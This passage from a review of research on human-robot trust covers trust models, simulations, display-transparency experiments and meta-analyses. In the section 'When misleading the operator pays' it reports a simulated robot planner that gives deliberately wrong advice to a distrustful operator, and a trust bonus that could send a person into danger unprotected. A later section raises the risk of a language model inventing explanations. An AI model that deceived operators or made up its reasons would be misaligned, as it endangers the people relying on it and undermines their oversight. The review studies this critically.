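Counting interruptions tells a robot whether trust seems to be rising or falling, but a robot that plans ahead also has to predict how its next action will change trust. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, use a model based on the Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. Two numbers set its shape: a stands for the operator's good experiences with the robot and b for the bad ones. The expected level of trust is

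trust = a / (a + b).

In their simulations, each success adds 10 to a and each failure adds 20 to b, because failures tend to affect trust more than successes do. If a = 100 and b = 50, trust is 100/150, or 0.67. One failure raises b to 70, and trust falls to 100/170, or 0.59. The next three successes bring it to 0.61, 0.63 and 0.65, and a fourth returns it to 0.67.

Trust also becomes harder to change with experience. If a = 1,000 and b = 500, trust is again 0.67, but one failure lowers it only to 0.66. This reasonably describes an operator who has worked with a robot for years.

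The model's trust values aren't directly comparable with the robot's success rate. Trust in a robot that succeeds 80% of the time eventually settles at 0.67, because at that level four successes cancel out one failure. For a robot that succeeds half the time, trust settles at 0.33. If calibrated trust means trust equal to the success rate, every operator in this model ends up trusting an imperfect robot too little.

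### When misleading the operator pays

Guo and colleagues applied the model to a reconnaissance mission in which a person and a robot search 15 sites. The robot enters each site first, scans it for threats, and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear. The person then decides and goes in. Wearing the gear takes time, and meeting a threat without it causes injury. Weighting the two kinds of loss as the researchers did gives these costs for each site:

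| | Person wears gear | Person doesn't wear gear |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat present** | 61 | 110 |
| **No threat** | 50 | 6 |

Gear is therefore worth wearing when the chance of a threat is above 47%. For comparison with the results below, a person who knew the exact chance at every site and always made the better choice would score about −676 on average over the whole mission, and someone who tossed a coin at each site would score about −851.

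The person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to trust, so someone with a trust of 0.67 follows it about two-thirds of the time. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what the person does otherwise:

- The person ignores the robot and relies on an intelligence report from before the mission. If the report puts the chance of a threat at 70%, the person wears the gear with a probability of 70%. The researchers call this the disuse model.
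- The person does the opposite of what the robot recommends. They call this the reverse psychology model.

The second assumption gives the robot a reason to mislead. Suppose trust is 0.33 and the robot is certain there is a threat. If it recommends the gear, the person wears it a third of the time, and the expected loss is 94. If it advises against the gear, the person wears it two-thirds of the time, and the expected loss falls to 77. The person then meets the threat and sees that the advice was wrong. Trust drops to 0.29, so at the next site the person is more likely to do the opposite of what the robot advises, which makes misleading advice even more effective.

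The robot can start giving bad advice even when trust is slightly above 0.5. Its planner favors situations in which the person's response is easy to predict, and very low trust makes the response as predictable as very high trust does. A failure lowers trust twice as much as a success raises it, so bad advice is the quickest way to reach such a situation.

A robot that expects a distrustful person to ignore it has no such incentive. It values high trust because it treats its scan as more accurate than the intelligence report. When Guo and colleagues made the robot treat the report as more accurate, it preferred low trust, so that the person would decide alone. This is sensible when the robot has less accurate information than its operator, but a robot designed only to maximise trust would never prefer low trust.

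The evidence for reverse psychology is weak. Guo and colleagues cite research on how people behave towards each other, but they collected no data on whether operators do the opposite of what robots advise.

### A reward for gaining trust

To stop the robot from misleading people, Guo and colleagues added a trust-seeking reward. Min Chen and colleagues had already found that maximising trust alone may not improve team performance, so the new reward keeps the score for the task and adds a bonus:

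reward at site k = task reward + λ(k) × (1 if trust rises, otherwise 0).

In the simulation, trust rises when the robot recommends gear and there is a threat, or advises against gear and there is none. The robot's bonus for earning trust at site k is λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(k/2)), which is about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and half a point at the tenth. The robot therefore has a strong reason to earn trust early and can concentrate on the task later.

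They ran 10,000 missions for each combination of starting trust, robot accuracy, expected behaviour and actual behaviour. These are the mean task scores, without the bonus points, for a robot whose scan was much more accurate than the intelligence report:

| Robot expects a distrustful person to | Distrustful person actually | Starting trust 0.67: no bonus | Starting trust 0.67: bonus | Starting trust 0.33: no bonus | Starting trust 0.33: bonus |
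|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite | Does the opposite | −798 | −801 | −768 | −833 |
| Do the opposite | Ignores the robot | −716 | −698 | −809 | −763 |
| Ignore the robot | Does the opposite | −801 | −800 | −878 | −877 |
| Ignore the robot | Ignores the robot | −700 | −700 | −711 | −713 |

The averages are precise to within a point or two, but single missions typically varied by about 140 points either way, so one team would struggle to notice most of these differences.

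When trust starts high, the bonus barely lowers the score, and in one case raises it by 18 points. When trust starts low, the effect depends on whether the robot correctly predicts how the person will respond. If it correctly expects the person to do the opposite of what it advises, the bonus lowers the score from −768 to −833, because the robot gives up a deception that was working. If the person instead ignores bad advice, the deception only wastes the robot's information, and the bonus raises the score from −809 to −763.

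The bonus also raises trust at the end of these low-trust missions from 0.22 to 0.35. Correcting the robot's assumption about people raises trust more. A robot that expects people to ignore it reaches 0.48 without any bonus, because it gives honest advice throughout.

The same is true of the score. Suppose an accurate robot meets distrustful operators and doesn't know whether they will ignore it or do the opposite. From the figures in the table, the robot scores best on average by expecting them to ignore it if fewer than about 47% do the opposite, and by misleading them without a bonus if more do. Expecting the opposite and adding the bonus never gives the best average score, although it limits the damage if designers have already built in the wrong assumption.

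Better sensors don't always help either, because a robot that gives misleading advice can mislead more reliably when its scan is more accurate. When the robot wrongly expected a person with low trust to do the opposite of what it advised, improving its scan lowered the score from −803 to −809.

The point values in the task also help explain why the bonus does little harm at high trust. Gear is worth wearing when the chance of a threat is above 47%, so the best advice is nearly always the advice most likely to prove right. If an injury took away 500 points instead of 100, gear would be worth wearing above 9%. Suppose the chance of a threat at the first site was then 12% and the person followed all advice. Recommending gear would save about 15 points on average, but advising against it would earn about 23 more points in expected bonus, because there would probably be no threat. The trust-seeking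 robot would therefore send the person in without gear.

Even a robot that gives the best possible advice loses trust under these rules. A site with a 70% chance of a threat is empty 3 times in 10, and the model then counts the robot's warning as a failure. With nearly perfect estimates, the robot's advice matches what the person finds only about 75% of the time, and trust falls from 0.67 to 0.63 by the end of the mission. A real operator who saw the 70% estimate might not blame the robot when the site was empty.

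### A simulation of whole teams

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) models larger teams over a longer time. An agent-based simulation represents each person and robot separately and tracks their interactions. In the main scenarios, five people and five robots work together for about 33 simulated hours. People's trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, changes with the outcomes they see and the messages they receive from robots.

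The paper's title calls the model empirically validated, but Kalluri collected no new data from people to validate it. Kalluri varied eight factors in the simulation, measured how strongly each one correlated with trust, and compared the results with a 2021 meta-analysis (a pooled statistical review) by Hancock and colleagues. The correlations for reliability, transparency, communication and people's general tendency to trust fell within the review's 95% confidence intervals, while those for warmth, expertise, experience with robots and frequency of collaboration fell outside them. The order of the factors from strongest to weakest was similar in the simulation and the review, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

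This is weaker support than it sounds. The comparison is partly circular because Kalluri also used the meta-analysis to set some of the model's parameters. The simulated correlation of 0.38 for transparency falls just inside the interval, but the benchmark of 0.45 isn't specific to transparency. The review pooled transparency, warmth and communication with other robot attributes, so all three share the same benchmark. Kalluri also gives the size of the review as 69 studies in one place and 142 in another.

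The scenarios produced a striking result, with the highest trust in the worst robots:

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at start | Mean final trust | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 59 | 51% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38 | 64% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61 | 51% |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73 | 33% |
| "Optimal" settings | 82% | 50 | 63 | 57% |

Kalluri concludes that trust and performance do not always match and that designers should aim for accurate trust rather than high trust. The advice is sound, but the starting values explain much of the result. Trust in the reliable robots rose by 18 points from a low start, while trust in the unreliable ones rose by only 3 from a high start. The gap between them shrank from 50 points to 35, so trust was moving in the right direction.

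Trust in the unreliable robots rose, which is odd because Kalluri set failures to affect trust 1.5 times as strongly as successes, and only a third of tasks succeeded. If outcomes alone had changed trust, total losses would have been about three times total gains. In the simulation, losses were about half of total gains. Something other than outcomes must have raised trust, perhaps the robots' messages. Kalluri treats the rise as a finding about how trust recovers from failures, but it could just as easily be a side effect of the model's design.

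The simulation is also a poor test of whether transparency helps a team. When Kalluri varied transparency alone, it accounted for 17% of the variation in trust but no more than 3% of that in task success. For communication, the figures were 20% and 1%. Kalluri suggests that such factors may improve performance by raising trust. If they did so in this model, large changes in trust would have visibly changed task success, but they didn't.

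### What simulated operators cannot show

Floyd and colleagues' simulated operators cannot lose trust in the robot. They interrupt slow runs and collisions at fixed rates, and the tenth collision affects them no more than the first. After repeated collisions, a real person might start to interrupt earlier or switch the robot off for good.

In the reconnaissance simulation, people's trust changes, but the reason the advice was bad has no effect on it. Guo and colleagues warn that misleading people could eventually make them stop using the robot, but their simulated person has to finish all 15 sites, so the score of −768 includes no penalty for being found out. Like Min Chen and colleagues' model, their trust model is mainly about ability, as they acknowledge. Someone who got hurt after the robot advised against gear, and then learned that it had detected the threat, would have a reason for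 distrust that no number of correct recommendations would remove.

An experiment with people could show which of the two assumptions about distrust is closer to the truth. The most informative sites would be those where the robot and the intelligence report agree. There, a person who ignores the robot would usually still follow the report, while a person who does the opposite of what the robot recommends would go against both.

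People also differ in how they weigh time against injury, but Guo and colleagues gave every simulated mission the same weights. People's differences seem to matter for trust. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), human participants gave the highest ratings to a robot that adapted to their preferences.

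## Experiments on showing operators a robot's goals, reasons and predictions

Simulated operators don't have to read a display, so researchers can't use simulations to test whether a clearer display would help. They have tested this on people instead, mostly students, by varying how much information the display shows. In the most useful experiments, the robot also gives some wrong advice.

Seeing reasons and predictions often helped participants, especially when they had to decide whether to follow advice. But better decisions didn't always come with higher trust, and in one experiment adding a single detail removed most of the benefit.

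### Choosing plans for several vehicles

A US Department of Defense project called IMPACT developed software that helps one operator run a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. The operator picks a "play", a template for a task such as scouting a road with a certain number of aircraft and ground vehicles. The project also aimed to build an agent that could recommend plays. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes two experiments in which people worked with a simulated agent of this kind.

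In the 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent offered two plans and a college student chose between them. The agent's first choice was sometimes wrong, and the student then had to reject it. The display used text, a pie chart and the appearance of the vehicles on a map to convey one of three amounts of information:

- the basic plan
- the plan and the agent's reasons for it
- the plan, the reasons and the predicted results, including how uncertain they were

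Students performed best with the fullest display, and were also best at accepting the agent's choice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. They took no longer to decide and reported no more workload. Their trust in the agent's ability to suggest and make decisions rose as the display showed more, so trust and accurate reliance improved together.

The fullest display added both predictions and uncertainty, so this experiment can't show which helped. Stowers and colleagues separated the two in a follow-up. One display showed the plan and the reasons, another added predictions, and the fullest added uncertainty as well. Participants again performed best with the fullest display and reported no more workload, but they took longer to decide when the display showed more information. The researchers had moved most of the information off the map into a separate area of text and sliding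 bars, which may explain why the delay appeared only in the follow-up.

The same kind of information had greater drawbacks in a 2014 experiment by Helldin and colleagues, in which people classified targets with the help of an automated system. Information about the accuracy and uncertainty of the system's sensors raised people's trust and accuracy, but it also slowed them down and increased their workload. A delay of a few seconds could matter a great deal during an attack, though it matters little when an operator is planning a patrol.

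Showing the agent's uncertainty probably helps because it tells the operator where to look for a mistake. For example, if the display shows that the agent is unsure whether a vehicle will arrive in time, the operator can check that part of the plan. Showing the agent's reasons helps when the operator has information that the agent lacks. Suppose the agent plans around three constraints, and the operator has read an intelligence report that makes one of them irrelevant. The operator is more likely to notice that a better plan may exist if the display lists the constraints as well as the plan.

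*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies of displays built on the SAT model. Trust rose with transparency only up to a point, and adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further. Yet in Stowers and colleagues' experiment, the display with uncertainty led to the best performance. An operator who learns when to doubt an agent can rely on it more accurately without trusting it more overall.

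### Watching the Autonomous Squad Member

The studies of the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated robotic mule, asked whether people understood and trusted a robot that they were watching. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, ran an early version with 45 college students. The robot moved along a fixed path on a map, and the students answered questions about what it was doing. The researchers assigned 15 students to each of three displays:

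- Status: icons for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications, in green, yellow or red.
- Surroundings: the same icons, plus zones on the map where shelling, communications or terrain would help or hinder the robot.
- Predictions: all of this, plus the expected state of the robot's resources at the end of the route and the uncertainty about each zone.

The students filled in two trust questionnaires both before and after the task. One was the short form of Schaefer's scale, and the other had 11 questions adapted from a widely used scale by Jian and colleagues.

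| | Status | Surroundings | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaefer's scale (0 to 100), before | 65.6 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Schaefer's scale, after | 65.3 | 79.0 | 73.0 |
| Adapted Jian scale (11 to 77), before | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Adapted Jian scale, after | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |

On both scales, trust rose only in the group that saw the surroundings. The changes on Schaefer's scale could easily be due to chance. On the Jian scale, the overall pattern was barely statistically significant, and no comparison between individual groups was significant.

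The scores after the task are less impressive than they look. On Schaefer's scale, the surroundings group ended nearly 14 points above the status group, but almost 10 of those points were there at the start, when the students had only seen a picture of the robot. A third questionnaire also favoured the two fuller displays, but Boyce and colleagues gave it only after the task, so its results may partly reflect the same initial difference.

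The fuller displays didn't improve students' answers to questions that all three groups could answer. The groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% on four of these questions. Students with the status display scored 31% when asked why the robot's resources had fallen, compared with 86% and 79% for the other groups, but their display didn't show the hazards that caused the losses. Workload was similar in all three groups.

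Selkowitz and colleagues ran a stronger experiment in 2017, in which each participant used four versions of the robot's display in varying order. This reduces the risk that one group starts out more trusting than another and skews the comparison. Participants searched a virtual environment for threats while monitoring the robot.

Even the simplest version included the robot's current goal, its location, its resources and its estimate of what the squad was doing. A fuller version added the motivator that most influenced the robot's actions, such as saving time or resources. The next added predictions of how many resources the robot would use and when it would arrive. The fullest version also marked uncertain information with a glow around the icons.

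Participants trusted the robot most when they saw its predictions without the uncertainty markings. Their trust was clearly higher than with either of the simpler displays, and they were better at predicting what the robot would do. The choice of display accounted for about 10% of the variation in trust. Adding the uncertainty markings lowered trust slightly, though by no more than chance could explain, and did not improve participants' understanding. Workload was the same with every display.

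Participants also understood the robot's reasons better when the display included predictions than when it showed the top motivator without them. This is surprising because the motivator is the part of the display that explains those reasons. People may understand an icon for saving fuel better when they can also see how much fuel the robot predicts it will have left.

These displays made the robot easier to understand, but the experiments can't show whether people's trust in it was accurate. Participants never had to decide whether to let the robot continue, so they couldn't rely on it too much or too little. This may also be why showing uncertainty helped with the vehicle plans but not with the mule. Participants in the planning task could use the uncertainty information to choose between plans, while those who watched the mule had no choice that depended on it.

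### When one more detail made decisions worse

RoboLeader is an agent that directs a team of robots to achieve goals set by an operator. Earlier studies found that it reduced operators' workload, but when it had a lot of autonomy, they tended to accept its suggestions too readily, which researchers call complacency. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested whether operators would become more critical if RoboLeader gave its reasons.

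In the first experiment, 60 people each guided a convoy through a simulated town on three half-hour missions. The convoy consisted of their own vehicle, a drone and a ground robot. Icons on the map marked possible hazards on the planned route, such as dense fog or a bomb, and a commander sent messages saying whether each danger was real or had passed. RoboLeader suggested a detour six times per mission, and two of the six were wrong. Participants had to accept or reject each suggestion while also watching camera feeds for threats. They had all the information they needed to decide correctly without RoboLeader's help.

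Twenty people saw only the suggestion. Another 20 also saw a short reason, such as "Dense Fog". The remaining 20 saw the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the report, such as one hour or four hours. The acceptance rates below come from the researchers' counts of errors. The gap between them is a simple measure of accurate reliance. It is 0 for someone who accepted everything and 100 for someone who never made a mistake.

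| One route on the map | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 39 | 72 | 50 |
| Correct decisions out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Showing people a short reason for RoboLeader's suggestions cut their acceptance of wrong suggestions by almost two-thirds and barely changed their acceptance of right ones. It didn't slow them down or add to their workload. The reason probably helped by showing people what to check. Someone who reads that a suggestion is meant to avoid fog can look for the commander's message about fog, while someone who sees only the suggestion has to work out what prompted it.

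Wright and colleagues had predicted that people would trust RoboLeader most when it gave a reason without the age of the report, but that group trusted it least. Its trust was statistically significantly lower than that of the group that also saw the age of the report, but the difference from the group given no reasons could be due to chance. Choosing a display by trust alone would have favored the one with the age of the report, whose users accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as people who saw only the reason.

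The researchers suggest that showing the age of a report made decisions worse because its meaning was ambiguous. Fog reported four hours ago has probably cleared, but a bomb may still be there, and the display gave no guidance on how to weigh the difference. They argue that people who felt unsure deferred to the agent.

Another suggested explanation is that the extra information overwhelmed people, but this is less convincing. The age of the report added only a few characters to the message, and people who saw it reported no more workload than the others. If anything, they felt less time pressure and frustration than people who saw only the reason. They also answered questions about their surroundings better, which may mean that they left the route to RoboLeader and paid attention to other things. However, they didn't spot more threats on the cameras.

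Some of these errors may reflect caution rather than complacency. The researchers had told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the planned route. Someone who couldn't tell whether an old bomb report still applied could sensibly take the detour, and the researchers would count this as complacency if the danger had passed. People who saw the age of the report also took longer on average to accept a wrong suggestion (7.9 seconds) than people who saw only the reason (6.1 seconds), so they don't seem to have accepted it without thinking. An experiment in which detours used up fuel or exposed the convoy to attack would separate caution from complacency more clearly.

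### What changed when operators could see both routes

In the first experiment, participants knew nothing about hazards on the detour. Wright and colleagues repeated it with 60 new participants whose map showed hazards on both routes. RoboLeader's reasons also became much longer, because they now listed these hazards and the weight each had in its suggestion.

| Both routes on the map | Suggestion only | With reasons | With reasons and age of reports |
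|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 52 | 53 | 49 |
| Correct decisions out of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

Showing the robot's reasons made almost no difference this time. The differences between displays in errors, correct decisions and trust were all small enough to be due to chance. This fits the idea that a reason helps when it adds information operators can't easily see for themselves. Here the map already showed the hazards on both routes, so RoboLeader's explanation mostly repeated what operators knew.

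The longer messages may also have had drawbacks. People took about 12.5 seconds per decision with reasons and 10.9 without them, although this difference was not quite statistically significant. Those who saw the age of the reports found an average of 40 threats on the cameras, compared with 48 for people who saw the reasons alone. This difference was also borderline, but it suggests that text about one task can take attention away from another.

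Among people who saw only the suggestion, the extra information about hazards on both routes reduced misuse, with 17% of wrong suggestions accepted instead of the first experiment's 54%. But it also increased disuse, with 69% of right suggestions accepted instead of 93%, and the number of correct decisions fell from 14.1 to 13.2.

In her dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) concludes that giving operators more information about their surroundings may offset some of the harm from ambiguous reasons. In the second experiment, people who saw the age of the reports did accept fewer wrong suggestions, but they also rejected more good ones, and their correct decisions fell from 14.7 to 13.4. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different people and choosing between two sets of hazards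 is harder than judging one. It still shows why a study of complacency should count both kinds of error, since an operator who rejected every suggestion would never be complacent but would get only 6 of the 18 decisions right.

Differences between people mattered more in the second experiment than in the first. Participants completed a questionnaire meant to measure how prone they are to complacency with automation. Those with high scores made worse decisions, as expected, but they also trusted RoboLeader less and rejected more of its good suggestions, which is the opposite of complacency. People with high scores may therefore struggle to judge automated advice, whether they accept too much of it or too little. In the first experiment, scores on the same questionnaire predicted neither trust nor the number of wrong suggestions that people rejected.

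In the first experiment, people who were good at mentally rotating objects made better decisions than people who were not when the display gave a short reason. With the other two displays, the two groups did about equally well. Operators still have to match a reason such as "Dense Fog" to a place on a map, and some people probably find this easier than others. The researchers suggest adapting the amount of explanation to each operator and what they already know, but they didn't test a display that does this.

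### Explanations from a robot with a faulty camera

In these experiments, the researchers controlled the reasons the agent gave. A robot can also generate explanations from the model it uses to make decisions. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues tested such a robot with 105 online participants. Their task resembles the reconnaissance mission that Guo and colleagues simulated.

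The robot searched buildings for danger and told its human teammate whether each one seemed safe. The teammate then chose whether to wear protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the person had to restart the mission. The robot had a sensor for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, a microphone that could pick up suspicious conversations, and a camera meant to detect gunmen. The researchers made the camera miss every gunman, so the robot sometimes called a dangerous building safe.

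Each participant received one of four kinds of message:

- the robot's conclusion alone (30 people)
- the conclusion and the readings from the weapons sensor and camera (31 people)
- the conclusion and the readings from all three devices (21 people)
- the conclusion and a level of confidence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment" (23 people)

These messages give a person very different chances of catching the fault. Suppose there are gunmen in a café, the camera has detected nobody, and the microphone has picked up a suspicious conversation. A person who gets all three readings can see that two of them conflict and may begin to doubt the camera. A person who gets only the camera and weapons sensor readings sees nothing wrong. A person who gets a confidence level of 78% learns that the robot could be mistaken, but not what to check.

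Wang and colleagues note that earlier work with such explanations had shown promise for calibrating trust. In this analysis, however, they combined all four groups to find which behaviour indicates how much someone trusts the robot. They compared people's actions with how they rated the robot's ability after each of the three missions.

Following the robot's advice was only weakly correlated with trust. The correlation was close to zero in the first mission, 0.24 in the second and 0.28 in the third. Making correct decisions was more strongly correlated with trust, at 0.26, 0.35 and 0.54. In the third mission, correct decisions accounted for about 29% of the variation in trust, and following advice for about 8%.

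People who ignored the robot's wrong recommendation and then followed its next one, which was right, reported the most trust. People who followed both recommendations, ignored both, or followed only the wrong one reported less trust, with no clear differences among these groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that trust may depend less on believing the robot is right than on understanding when it is right.

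This is a problem for robots that estimate trust from interruptions, like Floyd and colleagues' simulated vehicle. Such a robot would lower its estimate each time the operator stopped it from making a mistake. It would then underestimate the trust of the operators who understood it best, and might change behaviour they were happy with.

The result is compatible with the first RoboLeader experiment, where the group that made the best decisions reported the least trust, because Wright and colleagues compared groups with different displays while Wang and colleagues compared individuals. A display that shows an agent's mistakes can lower trust across a whole group, even if the people in that group who handle the mistakes best trust the agent most.

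The consequences of a mistake may also have affected trust. In the building search, people who followed bad advice could die and have to start again, which gave them a reason to rate the robot poorly. People who avoided this may have rated the robot more generously because their mission went more smoothly. The correlation between trust and correct decisions could therefore partly reflect how well the mission went. To test whether understanding the robot raises trust, researchers would have to vary how well people understand it and compare those who had equally successful missions.

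An explanation can also give the robot's actual reasons and still contain a false statement. The robot accurately reported a camera detection on which it had partly based its decision, but the camera was wrong. If separate software, such as a language model, writes the explanation, it could give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. None of these experiments tested that case. An operator might catch a false camera reading by comparing it with the microphone, but comparing sensors wouldn't reveal an invented reason that fit all the evidence.

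### Has any experiment isolated the effect of showing goals?

None of these experiments compared a display that showed the robot's goal with an otherwise identical display that hid it. Selkowitz and colleagues came closest, but even their simplest display showed the robot's goal. The vehicle-planning experiments varied the reasons, predictions and uncertainty shown for plans that every participant could see. Boyce and colleagues varied information about the robot's surroundings and future resources. The messages in the RoboLeader and building-search experiments explained advice and didn't reveal a goal the agent had chosen.

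Selkowitz and colleagues added the robot's top motivator to the simplest display, so their experiment provides some evidence about showing an operator the robot's weights. However, they report improvements in trust when the display included predictions, so even this experiment provides little evidence for showing the motivator alone.

Showing a fixed goal would probably have made little difference in any of these tasks, because participants already knew it. Showing the goal matters more when the robot can change it. For example, when Dannenhauer and colleagues' delivery drone turns away to avoid a fire, a display that still shows the delivery as its goal could stop the operator from assuming that it has gone elsewhere. The RoboLeader results suggest that showing the goal would help most when the operator cannot otherwise work it out, such as when the drone is out of sight.

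A proper test would need a robot that changes its goal during a mission, sometimes wisely and sometimes not, and an operator who can let it continue or call it back. One group of operators would see the robot's current goal, a second the reason for its behaviour, a third both, and a fourth neither. The reasons would need careful wording, because "turning back to help the injured driver" also reveals the new goal, while "crash detected ahead" leaves the operator to guess it. Researchers could then compare how often each group allowed the good changes and stopped the bad ones.

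## What reviews and meta-analyses find

An experiment of this kind would probably be small, like earlier ones, and small experiments rarely settle a question, so researchers also combine results from many studies. A meta-analysis converts each study's result into an effect size on a common scale and averages these, usually giving larger studies more weight. An effect size written as d or g is the difference between two group averages, expressed in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individuals vary). One written as r is a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

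By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If a change to a robot raises trust by a d of 0.5, a typical person who works with the changed robot trusts it more than about 69% of people who work with the original trust theirs.

### Which factors affect trust

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) was among the first papers to pool studies of trust in robots. The researchers found 29 papers from 1996 to 2010. Each study had to measure people's trust in a robot they had seen or worked with, either physically or on a screen. The researchers excluded studies of decision aids, so a study of an agent that mainly gives advice, like RoboLeader, might not have qualified. Eleven papers contained usable experimental comparisons and ten contained usable correlations.

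| Factor | Effect in experiments (d) | Number of studies | Correlation with trust (r) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot performance, such as reliability | 0.71 | 2 | 0.34 | 5 |
| Robot attributes, such as personality and closeness to the person | 0.47 | 8 | 0.03 | 5 |
| Environment, including the team and the task | 0.47 | 5 | 0.11 | 4 |
| Operator traits | −0.02 | 2 | 0.09 | 7 |
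| *All factors together* | *0.71* | *11* | *0.26* | *10* |

Robot performance is the factor most strongly associated with operator trust in both kinds of study. This is encouraging for designers, because they can improve a robot's reliability more easily than they can change its operator's personality.

But the evidence for this ranking is thin, because only two experiments varied the robot's performance. Their effects were similar (0.71 and 0.74), but two experiments can't cover many kinds of robot or failure.

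The five correlations for performance disagreed widely. Hancock and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the average) of 0.25 to 0.43, which is not much wider than a single study of all 607 participants would give. But the variance they report implies that the five correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.65. A rough calculation that allows for this spread gives an interval of −0.2 to 0.9, so the true average could be close to zero or much higher than 0.34.

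The result for operator traits is weaker still. One of the two experiments found almost no effect (0.01), and the other found a large negative one (−0.88). These average to −0.02 only if the first gets about 97% of the weight. Hancock and colleagues warn against concluding that operator traits are unimportant. They found too little research on experience, training, self-confidence, workload, personality and general tendency to trust. They also found too little on culture, the complexity and type of task, multitasking, and robots that raise false alarms.

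Five years later, the picture for people had changed. Schaefer, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation*, extended the search from robots to automation of all kinds. They used 30 studies that compared groups and 16 that reported correlations:

| Factor | Difference between groups (g) | Correlation with trust (r) |
|---|---|---|
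| Human-related | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Automation-related | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| *All factors together* | *0.48* | *0.34* |

In the group comparisons, human and machine factors had almost equal effects on trust. In the correlational studies, machine factors were much more strongly related to trust (0.41) than human factors were (0.16). On the scale of the first column, these correlations are equivalent to about 0.9 and 0.3. There were still too few studies of environmental factors to calculate an effect.

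Such rankings call for caution, partly because an effect size depends on how much the researchers varied the factor. Comparing a robot that succeeds 95% of the time with one that succeeds 50% of the time will probably show a larger effect on trust than comparing 95% with 90%. If studies of reliability use big contrasts and studies of training use small ones, reliability will rank higher even if an hour of training would do more for a particular team.

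*Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) updated the 2011 review and kept its three groups of factors: human, robot and context. With more studies available, it found significant individual factors in each group, including the human one, so the earlier near-zero result for operators probably reflects a shortage of studies. Kalluri's simulation of human-robot teams draws on this update.

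### Narrative reviews of transparency

These rankings show that robot design affects trust, but the 2011 results include no separate figure for transparency. Other reviewers have examined transparency directly and also asked whether it improves what operators do.

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, found five studies that had varied how much information an agent gave, including experiments on vehicle plans, the Autonomous Squad Member and RoboLeader. Showing an agent's reasons usually improved people's decisions and rarely slowed them down, and workload did not increase in the studies that measured it. Adding information beyond the reasons did not reliably help.

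The results also depended on which kind of decision the researchers counted. In Mercado and colleagues' vehicle-planning experiment, showing the agent's reasons raised correct acceptance of its advice by 11 percentage points and correct rejection by 12. The fullest display raised correct acceptance by only another 2 points, to 89%, but correct rejection by another 14, to 81%. Researchers who counted only correct acceptance would have found almost no benefit from the extra information.

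In a 2015 experiment, participants planned routes for a simulated team of soldiers and a robot. They used more fuel when the display predicted the consequences of each route than when it gave only reasons, so the extra information seems to have made their planning worse.

People's opinions of a display were a poor indicator of its value. In the first RoboLeader experiment, people rated the display that led to the best decisions as less usable than the other two. Results for trust were also inconsistent across the five studies.

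Bhaskara points out that none of the five studies directly tested whether transparency gave operators a more accurate understanding of how the agent worked. Designers assume that transparency provides this understanding, which improves the calibration of trust and then performance. Only one of the studies measured whether people understood the situation better.

A larger review suggests that transparency helps most when the operator has something to decide or control. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) examined 17 experiments from safety-critical fields. They grouped the experiments by whether the operator responded to an agent's proposals, supervised agents, or only monitored them. Transparency showed promise for improving situation awareness and performance in the first two roles, without adding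 to workload. The researchers do not extend this conclusion to monitoring.

This division fits the results for the simulated mule, which people could only watch. However, the 17 experiments covered three roles, so there were only a few for each. The effects also varied with the task, the type of agent and whether the information was part of the main display.

### Why two meta-analyses disagree about performance

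Two meta-analyses from 2023 differ on whether transparency improves performance. Sargent, Walters and Wickens reported benefits in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, who worked with Greg Jamieson at the University of Toronto, could not conclude that transparency improved performance on average.

Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, included only studies that assigned conditions at random, put people in a situation with some uncertainty and vulnerability, and compared displays that disclosed different information about the automation. Each study also had to measure trust, reliance, workload, situation awareness or task performance. She found 46 eligible experiments, of which 30 measured task performance.

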